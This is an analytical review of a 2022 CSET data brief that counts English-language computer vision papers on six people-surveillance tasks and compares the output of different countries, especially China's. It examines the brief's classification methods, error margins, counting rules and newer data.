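# CSET's 2022 Data Brief on AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations

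## What the brief is and the six research tasks it studies

In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) set out to measure how much of the world's published computer vision research deals with watching people, and which countries produce it. Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that extracts information from images and video. For example, a program might label a photograph "cat" or list the times a red car passes in an hour of street footage. The brief covers English-language papers from 2015 to 2019, when computer vision systems improved greatly on standard tests.

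The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, published the brief. CSET opened in January 2019, launched publicly a month later with a founding grant of $55 million, and by early 2022 employed 53 people full time to study AI, advanced computing and biotechnology for a policy audience. Much of their work concerned China. In its three-year progress report, CSET argued that policy debates about Chinese technology often relied on poor information and sometimes understated or exaggerated the threat. As an example, it cited its own 2019 conclusion that $70 billion, a figure circulating in Washington for China's annual spending on AI research and development, was probably about ten times too high. The surveillance brief is the same kind of work, because many people had strong impressions of Chinese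 surveillance research and the existing counts weren't good enough to confirm or correct them.

Ashwin Acharya was a research analyst at CSET, and Max Langenkamp was a semester research analyst, a post in CSET's internship program. James Dunham was a data scientist who specialized in software for processing scientific text. His doctoral work dealt with measurement problems in political science, according to his CSET profile, *James Dunham*.

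A "data brief" is one of the formats in which the center's data team presents its research, according to CSET's *Data* web page. Another data brief from January 2022, listed on CSET's *Reports* page, looked at how Chinese and American universities perform in two global rankings. The surveillance brief ranks countries rather than institutions, runs to 36 pages with its appendices and notes, and makes no formal policy recommendations. It was out by January 13, 2022, when a CSET newsletter listed it among the center's new reports. The center is continuing this kind of work with its newest project, ATLAS, which will use large language models to extract information from scientific papers and identify emerging areas of research, according to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

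### What earlier counts left out

The brief uses bibliometrics, the study of research activity by counting and classifying publications. An analyst sorts a large database of papers by subject and compares the totals across years or countries. Acharya and colleagues treat these totals as a sign of what a country's researchers are interested in and have incentives to work on. They note that the totals exclude classified work and research that companies don't publish.

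By 2022, analysts had already used counts of this kind to put China ahead in AI, especially in computer vision. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) tracked the most-cited 1 percent of each year's AI articles and found that China's share passed that of the United States in 2018. China took the lead in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but the United States was still ahead in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. Acharya and his co-authors cite this work for the statement that China is the largest producer of AI papers, although it measured shares of the most-cited articles rather than of all articles. The slip is probably harmless, since Murdick and colleagues noted that lower citation thresholds generally raise China's share.

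Their result also shows how much a single figure for "AI" can obscure, and computer vision is itself a very large category, with hundreds of thousands of papers, roughly a third of all published AI research. It includes papers on reading handwritten digits as well as papers on picking a face out of a crowd. China's lead in the field therefore has at least two possible explanations. Chinese researchers might be unusually interested in surveillance problems, or they might publish a great deal of computer vision research of every kind, including surveillance. A count of the whole field isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

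To separate them, Acharya and colleagues looked at research tasks, the particular problems that papers address. Papers With Code, a website that tracked AI benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare their systems), listed more than a thousand tasks in computer vision. Progress on some, such as object detection, helps many applications, while others are much narrower. The team chose six tasks relevant to watching people, used language models to find papers on them, and called those papers "visual surveillance research."

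The brief is motivated by the worry that better computer vision will help governments repress people. Its main example is Xinjiang, in northwest China, where security forces reportedly use a system called the Integrated Joint Operation Platform to monitor 13 million Uyghurs via facial recognition. That wording is a little imprecise. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a Human Rights Watch report based on a technical dissection of the platform's police app, describes the 13 million as Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and cameras with facial recognition as one source of data among several. The platform also draws on checkpoints, phone locations, and details that officials type in during home visits, so it depends heavily on paperwork and police labor as well as computer vision. Much of it appeared to run on simple rules, such as flagging a driver for investigation if the car was registered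 to someone else.

### The six tasks

Acharya and colleagues define visual surveillance research by what someone could do with an algorithm, so a paper counts because of the problem it tackles, regardless of its authors' intent or who funded it. This definition is broad, because the six tasks also have many ordinary uses, but it covers only the surveillance of people and excludes related work on vehicles and objects. For each task, Acharya and colleagues checked that its Papers With Code description or review papers on it mentioned surveillance.

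Face recognition identifies a person by comparing a photo or video of their face with a database of face images and finding the matching entry, if there is one. Social media companies can use it to tag people in photos, and police can use it to compare street camera footage with a file of ID photos. Human Rights Watch reports that some checkpoints in Xinjiang have machines that recognize people by their faces. A simpler variant checks one face against one picture. The Xinjiang police app, for example, has a function that compares a person with the photo on an ID card.

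Given a picture of someone from one camera, person re-identification software searches images from other cameras or later times and returns the ones that show the same person. It doesn't need the person's name. It may draw on the same techniques as face recognition, or on gait recognition, which tells people apart by how they walk. A 2017 study by Dat Tien Nguyen and colleagues, cited in the brief, combined whole-body images from ordinary and thermal cameras. The brief gives no harmless use specific to this task, but finding a lost child in a large train station would be one. Police could also use it for repression, by following a demonstrator camera by camera from a public square to her front door and only then finding out who she is.

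In action recognition, the input is usually a video clip and the output is a label for what the person in it is doing, such as running. Video games that respond to a player's gestures rely on closely related methods. The brief's example of a surveillance use is picking out individuals who behave abnormally in a crowd. The results depend heavily on who decides what is abnormal. Human Rights Watch found that the conduct Xinjiang authorities treat as suspicious includes "often avoiding using the front door." Its report doesn't indicate that cameras detected this behavior, but the example suggests what a police force might want software to look for.

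Emotion recognition software takes a photo of a person and returns a category such as anger. It usually relies on facial expressions, and Acharya and colleagues count "facial expression recognition" as another name for the task. Interface designers can use it to make a program respond to its user's mood. The brief's security examples are mostly proposals and small trials. WeSee, a British firm, worked with a law enforcement agency to analyze videos of interviewees, and its chief executive suggested using the technology to look for potential threats in train stations. Researchers at the Airport Research Institute in Beijing proposed a similar system to identify risky passengers. Under a repressive government, the same software would give police a pretext to stop people at a protest for looking angry.

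Crowd counting is the least personal of the six tasks because it counts the people in an image without needing to identify them. Businesses use it to track how many customers visit a shop, and it drew attention in 2020, when the news site Axios described crowd-counting apps as a must-have of the pandemic. Authorities can also use it to see how large a protest is and whether it is growing. The brief sometimes calls this task "crowd analysis" because it includes papers on the density and behavior of crowds.

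Facial spoofing detection protects face recognition systems from being tricked. It takes an image or video of the face presented to the camera and classifies the face as real or as a fake, such as a printed photo or a mask. Its benign use is in logins and fraud prevention, where it stops a thief from getting into an account with a picture of its owner. Acharya and colleagues suggest that it may also be used repressively, to keep journalists and activists from hiding their identity. They point out that designers have made clothing to confuse face recognition, and a government might want a system that such clothing can't fool.

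Spoofing detection, the last task, fits the surveillance label less well than the others do. Activists usually want to avoid being recognized at all, and a detector built to catch a thief posing as someone else won't necessarily catch them. The brief also cites a 2020 Reuters report on a deepfake, an AI-generated likeness, used in an attack on an activist couple, a case in which spoofing detection would help the activists. In an endnote, Acharya and colleagues say that they included the task for its potential relevance, and they acknowledge that it is small and that its link to surveillance "may be limited." This caveat deserves more prominence because one of the brief's three main findings concerns just three tasks, including spoofing detection.

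Only 2 percent of the papers dealt with more than one of the six tasks. However, 24 percent of the spoofing detection papers were also about face recognition, as one might expect, since spoofing detection exists to protect face recognition systems.

Acharya and colleagues found that papers on the six tasks made up less than 10 percent of computer vision research, a share that was fairly consistent across regions and over time. Researchers at Chinese institutions produced more than a third of the papers in both computer vision and visual surveillance, which made China by far the most prolific country in each. China's share was especially large, and growing, in person re-identification, crowd counting and facial spoofing detection, which the brief calls "emerging" tasks because the number of papers on each grew worldwide by more than 30 percent a year.

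## How papers were picked out and what share of computer vision they make up

Acharya and colleagues sorted five years of computer vision papers mostly with software. They started with a large database of publications, used one language model to identify the computer vision papers and another to find the research tasks named in them, and then drew up a list of terms to decide which papers counted as visual surveillance research.

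For example, an invented paper titled "Matching Pedestrians After Dark" has this abstract: "Re-ID systems lose accuracy at night. We combine image denoising with a new neural network and improve person re-identification across eight station cameras. The method could also be useful for video surveillance."

### From the merged corpus to computer vision papers

The papers came from CSET's merged corpus, which then held over 100 million publications from six sources. Dimensions, Web of Science and Microsoft Academic Graph are broad indexes of scholarly work. China National Knowledge Infrastructure covers Chinese publications, arXiv hosts preprints, and Papers With Code is a benchmark site.

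The same paper often appears in several of these sources, so CSET merges duplicates to avoid counting papers twice. Under the current rules, described in the *Documentation* of CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), two records count as one article if, for example, they share a title and an abstract. The merged record takes the earliest year. If the invented paper went up on arXiv in 2018 and appeared in a journal a year later, it would count once, for 2018.

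To find the computer vision papers, the team used a classifier that Dunham, Melot and Murdick described in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (2020). It was built on SciBERT, a language model pre-trained on scientific papers. Authors who post a paper on arXiv choose its subject tags, which editors review, and about 35,000 papers from 2010 to 2019 carried the computer vision tag. The classifier predicts from a paper's title and abstract whether it belongs under that tag, so the field's own researchers in effect define what computer vision is. This method finds far more of the relevant papers than a keyword search. CSET's earlier list of 100 terms found only 43 percent of the AI papers on arXiv, while a SciBERT classifier for AI as a whole found 85 percent.

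The computer vision classifier was tested on arXiv papers held back for that purpose. Of the papers it marked as computer vision, 87 percent carried the computer vision tag (its precision), and it found 81 percent of all the papers with that tag (its recall).

Most of the merged corpus comes from outside arXiv, where Dunham and colleagues had no labeled papers to test the classifier against, so they checked whether its results looked plausible in Web of Science. It marked 99 percent of articles in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* as computer vision and 4 percent of those in *Computational Linguistics*, which is reassuring. It also marked 55 percent of articles on remote sensing, a field that works largely with satellite images. These articles may well be computer vision, but few of them are about watching people, and they add to the total that the brief uses to calculate surveillance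 research's share.

Precision also tends to fall when the target papers are rarer. About 3 percent of the arXiv papers had the computer vision tag. If the share in a broader collection were 1 percent and the classifier made mistakes at the same rate on each kind of paper, its precision would drop from 87 to about 66 percent, because there would be fewer real computer vision papers and about as many false positives. Nobody has published the real share for the merged corpus, so the brief's computer vision total is less certain than the arXiv scores suggest.

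### From task terms to six tasks

The team then trained its own version of a system called SciREX to find out what problem each paper addresses. Jain, van Zuylen and colleagues (2020) introduced SciREX along with a set of 438 annotated papers. Papers With Code already recorded which papers reported results on which tasks. Jain and colleagues used software to mark the phrases in each paper that seemed to name a task, method, dataset or metric, and a human annotator corrected the marks.

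Their model learned to do the marking itself. It then compares phrases in pairs, estimates whether they refer to the same thing, and groups those that do as coreferences. It is also meant to separate the tasks behind a paper's results from those mentioned only in passing. Acharya and colleagues trained their version on Papers With Code data to find tasks in titles and abstracts. The brief describes the grouping of coreferences but doesn't mention a filter for passing references.

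In the invented abstract, the model should mark "Re-ID," "image denoising," "person re-identification" and "video surveillance" as task terms, and group "Re-ID" with "person re-identification." It could easily list a passing reference, like the one to video surveillance in the abstract's last sentence, as one of a paper's tasks, even though the reference only suggests a use.

The model's output was very noisy. It found over a million task terms in 68,400 computer vision papers from 2019. That is about 15 per paper, far more problems than a title and abstract usually cover. Most of the terms appeared in fewer than ten papers. Only 1,400 appeared in 20 or more, and about a hundred in 200 or more.

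The team reviewed those hundred by hand. Many were general-purpose tasks, such as object detection, and these appeared in about half of the 68,400 papers. Among terms tied to a particular application, the largest group concerned the surveillance of people. The team took face recognition, person re-identification, action recognition and emotion recognition from this group. Crowd counting and facial spoofing detection were too small to stand out this way, so the team found them through a separate search for the tasks whose paper counts had grown fastest from 2018 to 2019.

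The brief later reports that both tasks grew unusually fast, which is unsurprising because fast growth is how they got onto the list. Their growth over the full five years is still informative, since the search looked only at the last year. A small surveillance task that was shrinking would have had little chance of being included.

### Which terms count

Researchers use many names for the same task, so a search for "action recognition" alone would miss papers that refer only to "HAR," short for human activity recognition. To find other names, the team looked for terms that the SciREX model often grouped with the known ones. The team added a term only if the model had treated it as a coreference of the task in at least 5 percent of the papers that contained it, and if adding it increased the task's paper count by at least 5 percent.

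For example, suppose a task already has 1,000 papers and a candidate term appears in 200 papers. The model must have linked the term to the task in at least 10 of those 200, and at least 50 of the 200 must be new to the task.

The team then checked each surviving term on Papers With Code. If the site didn't list it, they looked at the ten most cited papers from 2015 to 2019 that used it. They rejected "spoofing attacks" because many of the top papers dealt with fake fingerprints, irises or palmprints. They added the approved terms and ran the search again. After three rounds, they found no new terms to add.

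The manual check was necessary because the model's grouping can be poor on short texts. When Jain and colleagues tested their system on a separate collection of abstracts, its precision in grouping coreferences was 19 percent. It did much better on their own collection of full papers, where many coreferences are simple abbreviations.

The brief's text gives the final number of terms as 39, but its table lists 40, probably because of a counting error.

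| Task | Terms listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd counting | 12 | people counting, crowd density, people tracking |
| Facial spoofing detection | 8 | face liveness detection, face anti-spoofing |
| Action recognition | 6 | activity recognition, HAR |
| Emotion recognition | 6 | expression recognition, FER |
| Person re-identification | 5 | re-ID, person detection |
| Face recognition | 3 | facial recognition, face detection |

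Face recognition, the largest task, has the shortest list of terms, partly because each term had to add 5 percent more papers. Face recognition had over a thousand papers in 2019, so a new term needed to bring in roughly 50 papers a year. For spoofing detection, with 83 papers that year, four or five were enough. The rule keeps out hundreds of thousands of terms that appear in a single paper, but it also drops less common names for big tasks, and the papers missed this way can add up. "Face verification," the usual name for checking one face against one picture, isn't on the list. Neither is "person recognition," although the brief gives it as another name for person re-identification.

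Some of the included terms are very broad. "Face detection" means locating a face in an image, as a phone camera does to focus, without identifying anyone. "Person detection" does the same for whole bodies and is as necessary for driver-assistance systems as for security cameras. "People tracking" follows individuals from frame to frame, which is an odd fit for crowd counting. These terms probably passed because they often occur alongside the narrower tasks. The brief doesn't break its counts down by term, so readers can't tell how many papers these terms added.

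Acharya and colleagues were much stricter about other tasks. They left out face alignment, which adjusts a face image before recognition, because it is a more basic step and also improves photo filters. The same argument applies to face detection. They excluded vehicle re-identification because it doesn't concern people, and image denoising because it is as useful for wedding photos as for security footage. They also left out anomaly detection because they considered it too broad.

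They also excluded "video surveillance" and "public safety." Neither term names a particular research problem, and either could bring in papers about watching vehicles. Papers that use these terms still count if they also contain a term from the list, as 26 percent of them do. The invented paper is one of these, so it counts once, under person re-identification, and neither "image denoising" nor "video surveillance" affects the result. But if its abstract had said only that the method "matches pedestrians across cameras," the paper would not have counted, even though the research was the same.

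### The share and its likely error

By this count, researchers published about 14,000 visual surveillance papers between 2015 and 2019, or 5.5 percent of the roughly 260,000 papers in computer vision. The brief often rounds this share to 6 percent. Adding the general terms, such as "video surveillance", would have raised it to less than 7 percent, so excluding those terms left out at most about 4,000 papers.

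The brief is inconsistent about how much the share varies. Its summary and CSET's web page for the brief both give a range of about 5 to 8 percent across regions and years, but the body puts both the United States and the European Union at 4 percent in 2019. The range should therefore start at 4 percent, and readers who see only the summary will think the regions are more alike than the data show.

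A more serious problem is that the brief gives no precision or recall for its surveillance papers. The nearest evidence comes from *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022), by Yousuf, Biswas and colleagues, including Dunham. They built a rival system, EneRex, and compared it with the original SciREX model on full papers. SciREX found 85 percent of the tasks in the reference data (its recall), but only 17 percent of the groups of terms it returned matched one of those tasks (its precision). EneRex had a recall of 59 percent and a precision of 21 percent.

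There are good reasons to think that the brief's counts are more precise than 17 percent, a figure that would make most of its 14,000 papers mistakes. The test penalized SciREX for every irrelevant phrase it returned from a long paper, whereas the brief counts only 40 common terms. Marking "higher accuracy" as a task, for example, lowers the model's precision in the test but doesn't change the brief's count. The test's reference data were also incomplete and often used standardized names. Yousuf and colleagues found that 67 percent of the reference task names didn't appear in that form in the papers. They accepted near matches, but a correct answer in different words could still count as wrong.

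The relevant figure for the brief is the share of papers with "face recognition" among their extracted terms that actually present work on face recognition. It is probably far above 17 percent, since authors have little room in an abstract for tasks they aren't working on. But some abstracts do mention a task only in passing, and broad terms such as "face detection" bring in papers that arguably don't belong at all.

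The recall of 85 percent doesn't apply to the brief either, and the brief's recall may be lower. A full paper names its main task many times, which gives the model many chances to detect it, but an abstract may name it only once. On a sample of papers, Yousuf and colleagues found that EneRex extracted 26 percent more when it had introductions and conclusions as well as abstracts. That figure covers everything extracted, including mistakes, and comes from a different system, but it suggests that abstracts alone leave some tasks out. However, a frequent phrase like "face recognition" should be easier for a model to learn than the average task name.

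The true number of surveillance papers is the number found, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If precision and recall were both 80 percent, the errors would cancel out and the share would not change. For the true share to be 10 percent of the 260,000 papers, there would have to be 26,000 surveillance papers. The method would have had to miss almost half of those, even if every paper it found were correctly identified.

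Mistakes in the computer vision total could also raise the share. If only 66 percent of those 260,000 papers were really about computer vision, as in the hypothetical case above, and all the surveillance papers were genuine, the share would be about 8 percent. Moderately low recall would then bring it to 10. Reaching that figure takes several errors in the same direction, while the broad terms push the other way, so the brief's headline claim of "less than 10 percent" is probably right for the six tasks as defined, though the estimate is too rough for the decimal in 5.5 percent to mean much.

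Labeling a few hundred papers by hand would have settled much of this. CSET's data team has since done such a test for AI safety research. ETO staff labeled 2,806 articles to build a classifier, and ETO reports a precision of 73 percent and a recall of 80 percent.

### English only, and the prospects for repeating the study

Both language models were trained on English text, so the brief is limited to English even though the merged corpus included a large Chinese database. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that this limit probably understates China's share of world research. It may also have affected the choice of tasks, since a surveillance problem that researchers discuss mainly in Chinese wouldn't have made the list of common terms. Its effect on the 5.5 percent figure depends on whether computer vision papers in other languages deal with surveillance more or less often than those in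 English, and the brief has no data on this.

Toney and Dunham (2022) proposed a classifier that can also sort papers in other languages, but it assigns papers to fields of research, which are much broader than a task such as crowd counting.

The data needed to repeat the study exactly is hard to get. The brief links to a GitHub repository with its search queries, but those ran on the merged corpus, which isn't public because of licensing restrictions. The corpus has also changed, and now has over 280 million articles from five sources, of which only arXiv and Papers With Code were among the original six.

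Microsoft Research stopped updating Microsoft Academic Graph at the end of 2021, just before the brief came out, and withdrew access to old releases. OpenAlex, an open database, has replaced it in the corpus. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that removing Web of Science reduced the number of publications by about 7 percent as of May 2025, fairly evenly across regions and fields. The loss of Chinese sources is less even. ETO and many other organizations outside China can no longer get data from many China-based journals, so extending the study to Chinese-language papers would be harder now than in 2022.

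Papers With Code is no longer live either. It shut down in July 2025, but its data are still publicly available, according to Coursera. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* adds that the live benchmark tables and the old programming interface are gone. Niels, a member of the open-source team at the AI platform Hugging Face, is working on a revival in which AI agents extract results from papers and he checks them. A researcher could still train a model on the archived data, but couldn't look up a newer term on the original site the way the brief's authors did.

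A new study could update the method. CSET has already replaced SciBERT with a newer model, SPECTER, for finding computer vision papers. For research on large language models and chips, it uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarize each paper's problem and methods in one sentence, based on the title and abstract, and then to classify the paper from that summary. The same approach could work for surveillance tasks without relying on a list of 40 terms. A capable model should be able to identify a paper on matching pedestrians across cameras as person re-identification research, even if the paper never uses that phrase.

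## Which countries publish the research, and on which tasks

Acharya and colleagues assigned their roughly 14,000 surveillance papers to countries by where the authors' institutions were at publication, regardless of the authors' nationality. They used fractional counting, so if the institutions were in more than one country, each country got an equal fraction of the paper. The way papers are assigned determines which country ranks second. In the brief's example, a paper by authors from Tsinghua University in China and Carnegie Mellon University in the United States adds half a paper to each country's total.

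The split ignores how many authors each country had. A paper with three authors in Britain and one in the United States counts as half a paper for each. *S&E publications, by selected country and rest of world* (2026), from the US government's science statistics agency (NCSES), instead divides credit by the proportion of authors, so Britain would get three quarters of that paper. Acharya and colleagues avoided that method because it needs more assumptions about who contributed what. Dividing by institution would also require software that can match different names for the same place, such as "Oxford University" and "University of Oxford".

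The alternative is whole counting, which gives every contributing country a full paper. An appendix to the brief has both counts for the ten largest publishers of surveillance research from 2015 to 2019:

| Country | Whole papers | Fractional count | Share with foreign co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6,293 | 5,600 | 21% |
| United States | 1,894 | 1,326 | 56% |
| India | 1,681 | 1,596 | 10% |
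| United Kingdom | 751 | 483 | 64% |
| Australia | 496 | 319 | 65% |
| South Korea | 457 | 390 | 27% |
| France | 395 | 272 | 56% |
| Japan | 387 | 300 | 42% |
| Italy | 307 | 218 | 51% |
| Germany | 304 | 236 | 39% |

The United States ranks ahead of India when each country gets full credit for every paper it contributed to, but behind India when credit is split among the co-authors' countries. More than half of the American papers had co-authors abroad, so the United States received at most half a credit for each of those. India rarely lost credit this way. Both rankings are valid, but a claim about second place means little without the counting method. China ranks first by both methods, with more than three times as many papers as its nearest rival.

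China's share of the world's surveillance papers also rose, from 36 percent in 2015 to 42 percent in 2019, while other regions' shares held steady or fell. The brief's figure for the growth of Chinese surveillance research, about 14 percent a year, looks too low. For China's share to rise that much, its output had to grow about 4 percent a year faster than the world's. If growth was steady, world output seems to have grown by around 15 percent a year, because 3,713 of the 14,000 papers came out in 2019.

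### Volume and focus

These totals don't yet separate an interest in surveillance from sheer volume of computer vision research. For that, the useful number is the share of each region's computer vision papers that deal with the six tasks. In 2019 it was 6 percent in China, the same as in 2015. It was 4 percent in the United States and the European Union, and between 7 and 8 percent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. (The last group is a very mixed one, with Egypt, Iran, Israel and Pakistan all in it.)

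China's focus on surveillance is somewhat stronger than America's but not unusual. It leads in surveillance papers mostly because it publishes so much computer vision research. China produced about 5,600 surveillance papers over the five years. If surveillance had made up only 4 percent of its computer vision research, as it did in the United States, China would still have produced about 3,700, more than twice India's total.

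India published more surveillance research than the United States, despite producing fewer computer vision papers overall, because it devoted nearly twice the share of them to surveillance. Dividing each country's fractional count of surveillance papers by its 2019 surveillance share gives a rough five-year total of about 33,000 computer vision papers for the United States and 21,000 for India. India is therefore a better place than China to look for an unusual research interest in surveillance, although the brief doesn't examine the reasons.

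China does stand out for its share of AI papers on computer vision, which was 39 percent in 2019, against 30 percent worldwide. Of those computer vision papers, 6 percent were on surveillance in China and 5.5 percent worldwide. These shares mean that about 23 of every 1,000 Chinese AI papers were on surveillance, compared with about 17 of every 1,000 worldwide.

These results come from rounded figures, and rounding alone could put the Chinese number anywhere from 21 to 26, but the gap is still large enough to matter. Surveillance makes up a larger share of Chinese AI research mainly because computer vision makes up a larger share of it.

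China ranks below three other regions in the brief's chart of the share of each region's computer vision research that targeted surveillance tasks, and the discussion of that chart describes the Chinese proportion as "not unusually high." A sentence on the next page mistakenly says the opposite, attributing China's high output to the fact that "a particularly large share of Chinese computer vision research targeted surveillance tasks." Most likely a "not" was dropped in editing, but anyone who reads only that paragraph will be misled about the finding.

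According to the brief, the United States and its allies and partners together published slightly more surveillance research than China, and China was ahead of them on only some of the tasks. Weiss (2022) misread the results in an article for the trade site ID Tech Wire. He wrote that China's output exceeded that of the Western world combined, and he took the results as a sign that China's commitment to building surveillance systems far exceeds that of other countries.

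### Emerging and established tasks

Acharya and colleagues contrast the three fast-growing "emerging" tasks with three "established" ones, which had hundreds of papers a year and grew more steadily. Academic research as a whole grew by 2 percent a year. Their chart breaks each task down by region, and Weiss's article gives China's percentages.

| Task | Group | Papers in 2019 | China's share, 2015–2019 |
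|---|---|---|---|
| Person re-identification | Emerging | almost 600 | 56% |
| Crowd counting | Emerging | 189 | 46% |
| Facial spoofing detection | Emerging | 83 | 42% |
| Face recognition | Established | over 1,000 | 39% |
| Action recognition | Established | hundreds | 35% |
| Emotion recognition | Established | hundreds | 32% |

Weiss describes China's shares of the established tasks as disproportionate too, but that depends on the baseline. If 5,600 surveillance papers were 6 percent of China's computer vision output, the country published about 93,000 of the world's 260,000 computer vision papers, or 36 percent. Compared with that figure, China's share of action recognition papers is ordinary and its share of emotion recognition papers is low. The low share is a little surprising, given how often emotion recognition comes up in discussions of Chinese policing.

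China is especially overrepresented in re-identification research, producing almost two thirds of the papers by 2019. The number of papers on this task grew from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, or about 41 percent a year, and no other task matched it in both size and growth.

Spoofing detection supports the brief's finding about emerging tasks much less strongly than re-identification does. At 30 percent annual growth, a field with 83 papers in 2019 would have had about 29 in 2015, and a few busy laboratories could account for the increase. China published perhaps 15 or 20 more papers over five years than its 36 percent baseline implies. Its share of both spoofing detection and crowd counting was close to half by 2019, so the direction is the same as in re-identification, but the finding would be easier to defend if it were mostly about re-identification.

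*Measuring AI Development*, another CSET data brief (Clark, Miller and Gelles, 2021), provides a good independent check on the re-identification result because it searched for this research without using task terms. The search started from 14 important papers, 12 of which belonged to a single cluster of papers linked by citations. The brief analyzed the whole cluster, 3,282 papers from 2010 to 2020. China accounted for 58 percent of the cluster's country affiliations and the United States for 13 percent.

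The two studies draw on the same CSET corpus, so gaps in the underlying data would affect both. But they cover different years, count papers differently and differ in scope, since the cluster can include work on re-identifying vehicles and objects. Their figures of 58 and 56 percent are still very close, which makes it unlikely that China's lead is a product of the term list. China-affiliated papers also drew 60 percent of the cluster's citations, so the lead isn't made up of papers that nobody reads. Clark and colleagues found that publications leveled off in 2020, the year after the surveillance brief's data end, so "emerging" describes 2015 to 2019 and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

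### Two of the most cited papers

In the most cited crowd-counting paper of 2019, *Learning from Synthetic Data for Crowd Counting in the Wild*, Wang, Gao and colleagues set out to fix a shortage of training data. Someone normally has to mark every head in a crowd photo by hand, which is slow and error-prone. The team instead used the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where software can record where each figure is standing.

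They chose 100 places in the game's fictional city, set up four virtual cameras at each, and varied the weather and time of day. The game can show at most 255 people at once, so for dense crowds they filled one part of the scene at a time and merged the pictures. This produced 15,212 images containing more than 7.6 million labeled people.

Training an older counting network on these game images before real photos cut its errors by around 30 percent. On one set of real photos, which showed an average of 815 people, the team's best network was off by 102 people on average, compared with 132 for the previous record. The team also tried making the game images look more like photographs, so that a network could learn to count real crowds without hand-labeled photos.

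Wang and colleagues worked at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the "Seven Sons," a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the country's national security apparatus. Acharya and colleagues mention this and quote the paper's reference to video surveillance and public security as applications. They leave out two other applications the paper lists, planning public areas and monitoring traffic flow. This small omission makes the paper seem more focused on security than it is.

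The leading spoofing detection paper of that year came from Hong Kong Baptist University. *Multi-Adversarial Discriminative Deep Domain Generalization for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Shao, Lan and colleagues, 2019) addressed the problem that detectors work on the kinds of fakes they were trained on but fail on new ones. A detector may learn, for example, to recognize the lighting in one laboratory's recordings instead of features of real faces. Shao and colleagues trained a network on several datasets together and pushed it toward features that hold across all of them. It outperformed earlier systems on several spoofing tests.

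The brief doesn't state whether its total for China includes Hong Kong, but it probably does. Hong Kong is missing from the list of China's ten most frequent foreign partners, which ends with Taiwan and South Korea at 28 papers each, and mainland researchers surely wrote more than 28 papers with colleagues in Hong Kong. In a field of 83 papers a year, one active Hong Kong laboratory could noticeably change China's share.

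### Collaboration and institutions

China and the United States collaborated with each other more than with any other country. They shared 525 surveillance papers over the five years. These made up about 28 percent of the surveillance papers with a US affiliation and half of US international collaborations in this area, but only about 8 percent of China's surveillance papers. Australia wrote an even larger share of its papers with China, 219 of 496.

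This is roughly in line with AI research generally. CSET found elsewhere that US-Chinese collaborations made up 24 percent of both countries' highly cited AI publications in 2019. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that American researchers avoided surveillance topics when they worked with Chinese colleagues. The ties may have loosened since, judging by *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article in The Strategist on 74 technologies.

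These joint papers are also a reason to be careful with phrases like "Chinese research" and "American research." When a table credits half of a joint paper to each country, the same work can look like two separate contributions.

The brief doesn't show which universities or companies publish the most surveillance research. It doesn't rank institutions, and its named examples each come from a single highly cited paper. Clark and colleagues do rank the organizations in a cluster of re-identification papers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences came first with 253 papers, 8 percent of the cluster, and eight of the top ten organizations were Chinese. The other two were Queen Mary University of London and the University of Technology, Sydney. About three quarters of the more than 600 organizations in the cluster were universities, and only 6 percent were private companies.

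### Newer country counts

The closest thing to an update is the Research Almanac from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks English-language papers by field. A 2026 refresh, described in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, extended the data through 2024. For computer vision between 2019 and 2024, ETO counts 201,008 papers with authors in China, 72,292 in India and 62,601 in the United States. Over those years, annual output doubled in China and rose by 164 percent in India, but by only 25 percent in the United States.

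The Almanac uses whole counting, so ETO would credit the Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon paper once to China and once to the United States. Whole counting normally raises the US count relative to India's, as it did in the brief's table. Even so, India is now ahead of the United States in computer vision, and fractional counting would probably widen its lead.

The percentages are harder to compare. ETO gives China 35 percent of computer vision papers, about the same as the 36 percent worked out above for 2015 to 2019. This doesn't establish that China's rise has stalled, because the Almanac's world total includes papers with no recorded country, which lowers every country's share, whereas the brief excludes them. Whole counting, on the other hand, raises China's share. CSET has also changed its classifier and several data sources since the brief. A difference of a few points between the two sets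 of figures therefore means very little.

Comparisons within the Almanac are safer. Its computer vision counts, divided by ETO's totals for all AI papers, put computer vision at about 44 percent of China's AI papers from 2019 to 2024, 39 percent of India's, 24 percent of America's and about 31 percent of the world's. China's concentration on computer vision, which explained most of its surveillance output in the brief, has lasted.

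China also leads among the most cited tenth of computer vision papers, with 44 percent to America's 20. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, finds an even wider gap. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), which covers highly cited papers from 2020 to 2024, gives computer vision a "high" risk of Chinese monopoly. According to The Strategist's 2026 update, a country must have more than three times the output of its nearest competitor and at least eight of the top ten institutions for a technology to receive this rating. By ETO's count, China has a little over twice the American number. Differences in counting rules and databases could account for much of the disagreement.

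Paper Copilot's *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* lists 8,192 authorships from China and 2,966 from the United States at a leading computer vision conference, but it counts each author separately, so a paper with ten authors counts ten times. Hung (2025) uses fractional counting but covers AI as a whole. It finds that the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57 percent in 2000 to less than 25 percent in 2025. None of these sources separates out the six surveillance tasks, so they can't show whether surveillance still makes up about 6 percent of Chinese computer vision research.

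## What paper counts say about surveillance in practice and about policy

Acharya and colleagues note in their conclusion that even a complete count of papers, in every language, wouldn't show how well a government can watch its people. A small country with skilled engineers and enough money, such as Singapore or Israel, can adapt methods published in China or the United States without publishing much itself. Surveillance in practice also depends on how many cameras are installed, whether officials can combine data from many sources, and whether a country's institutions let citizens resist. The Xinjiang police platform, for example, needed far more than cameras.

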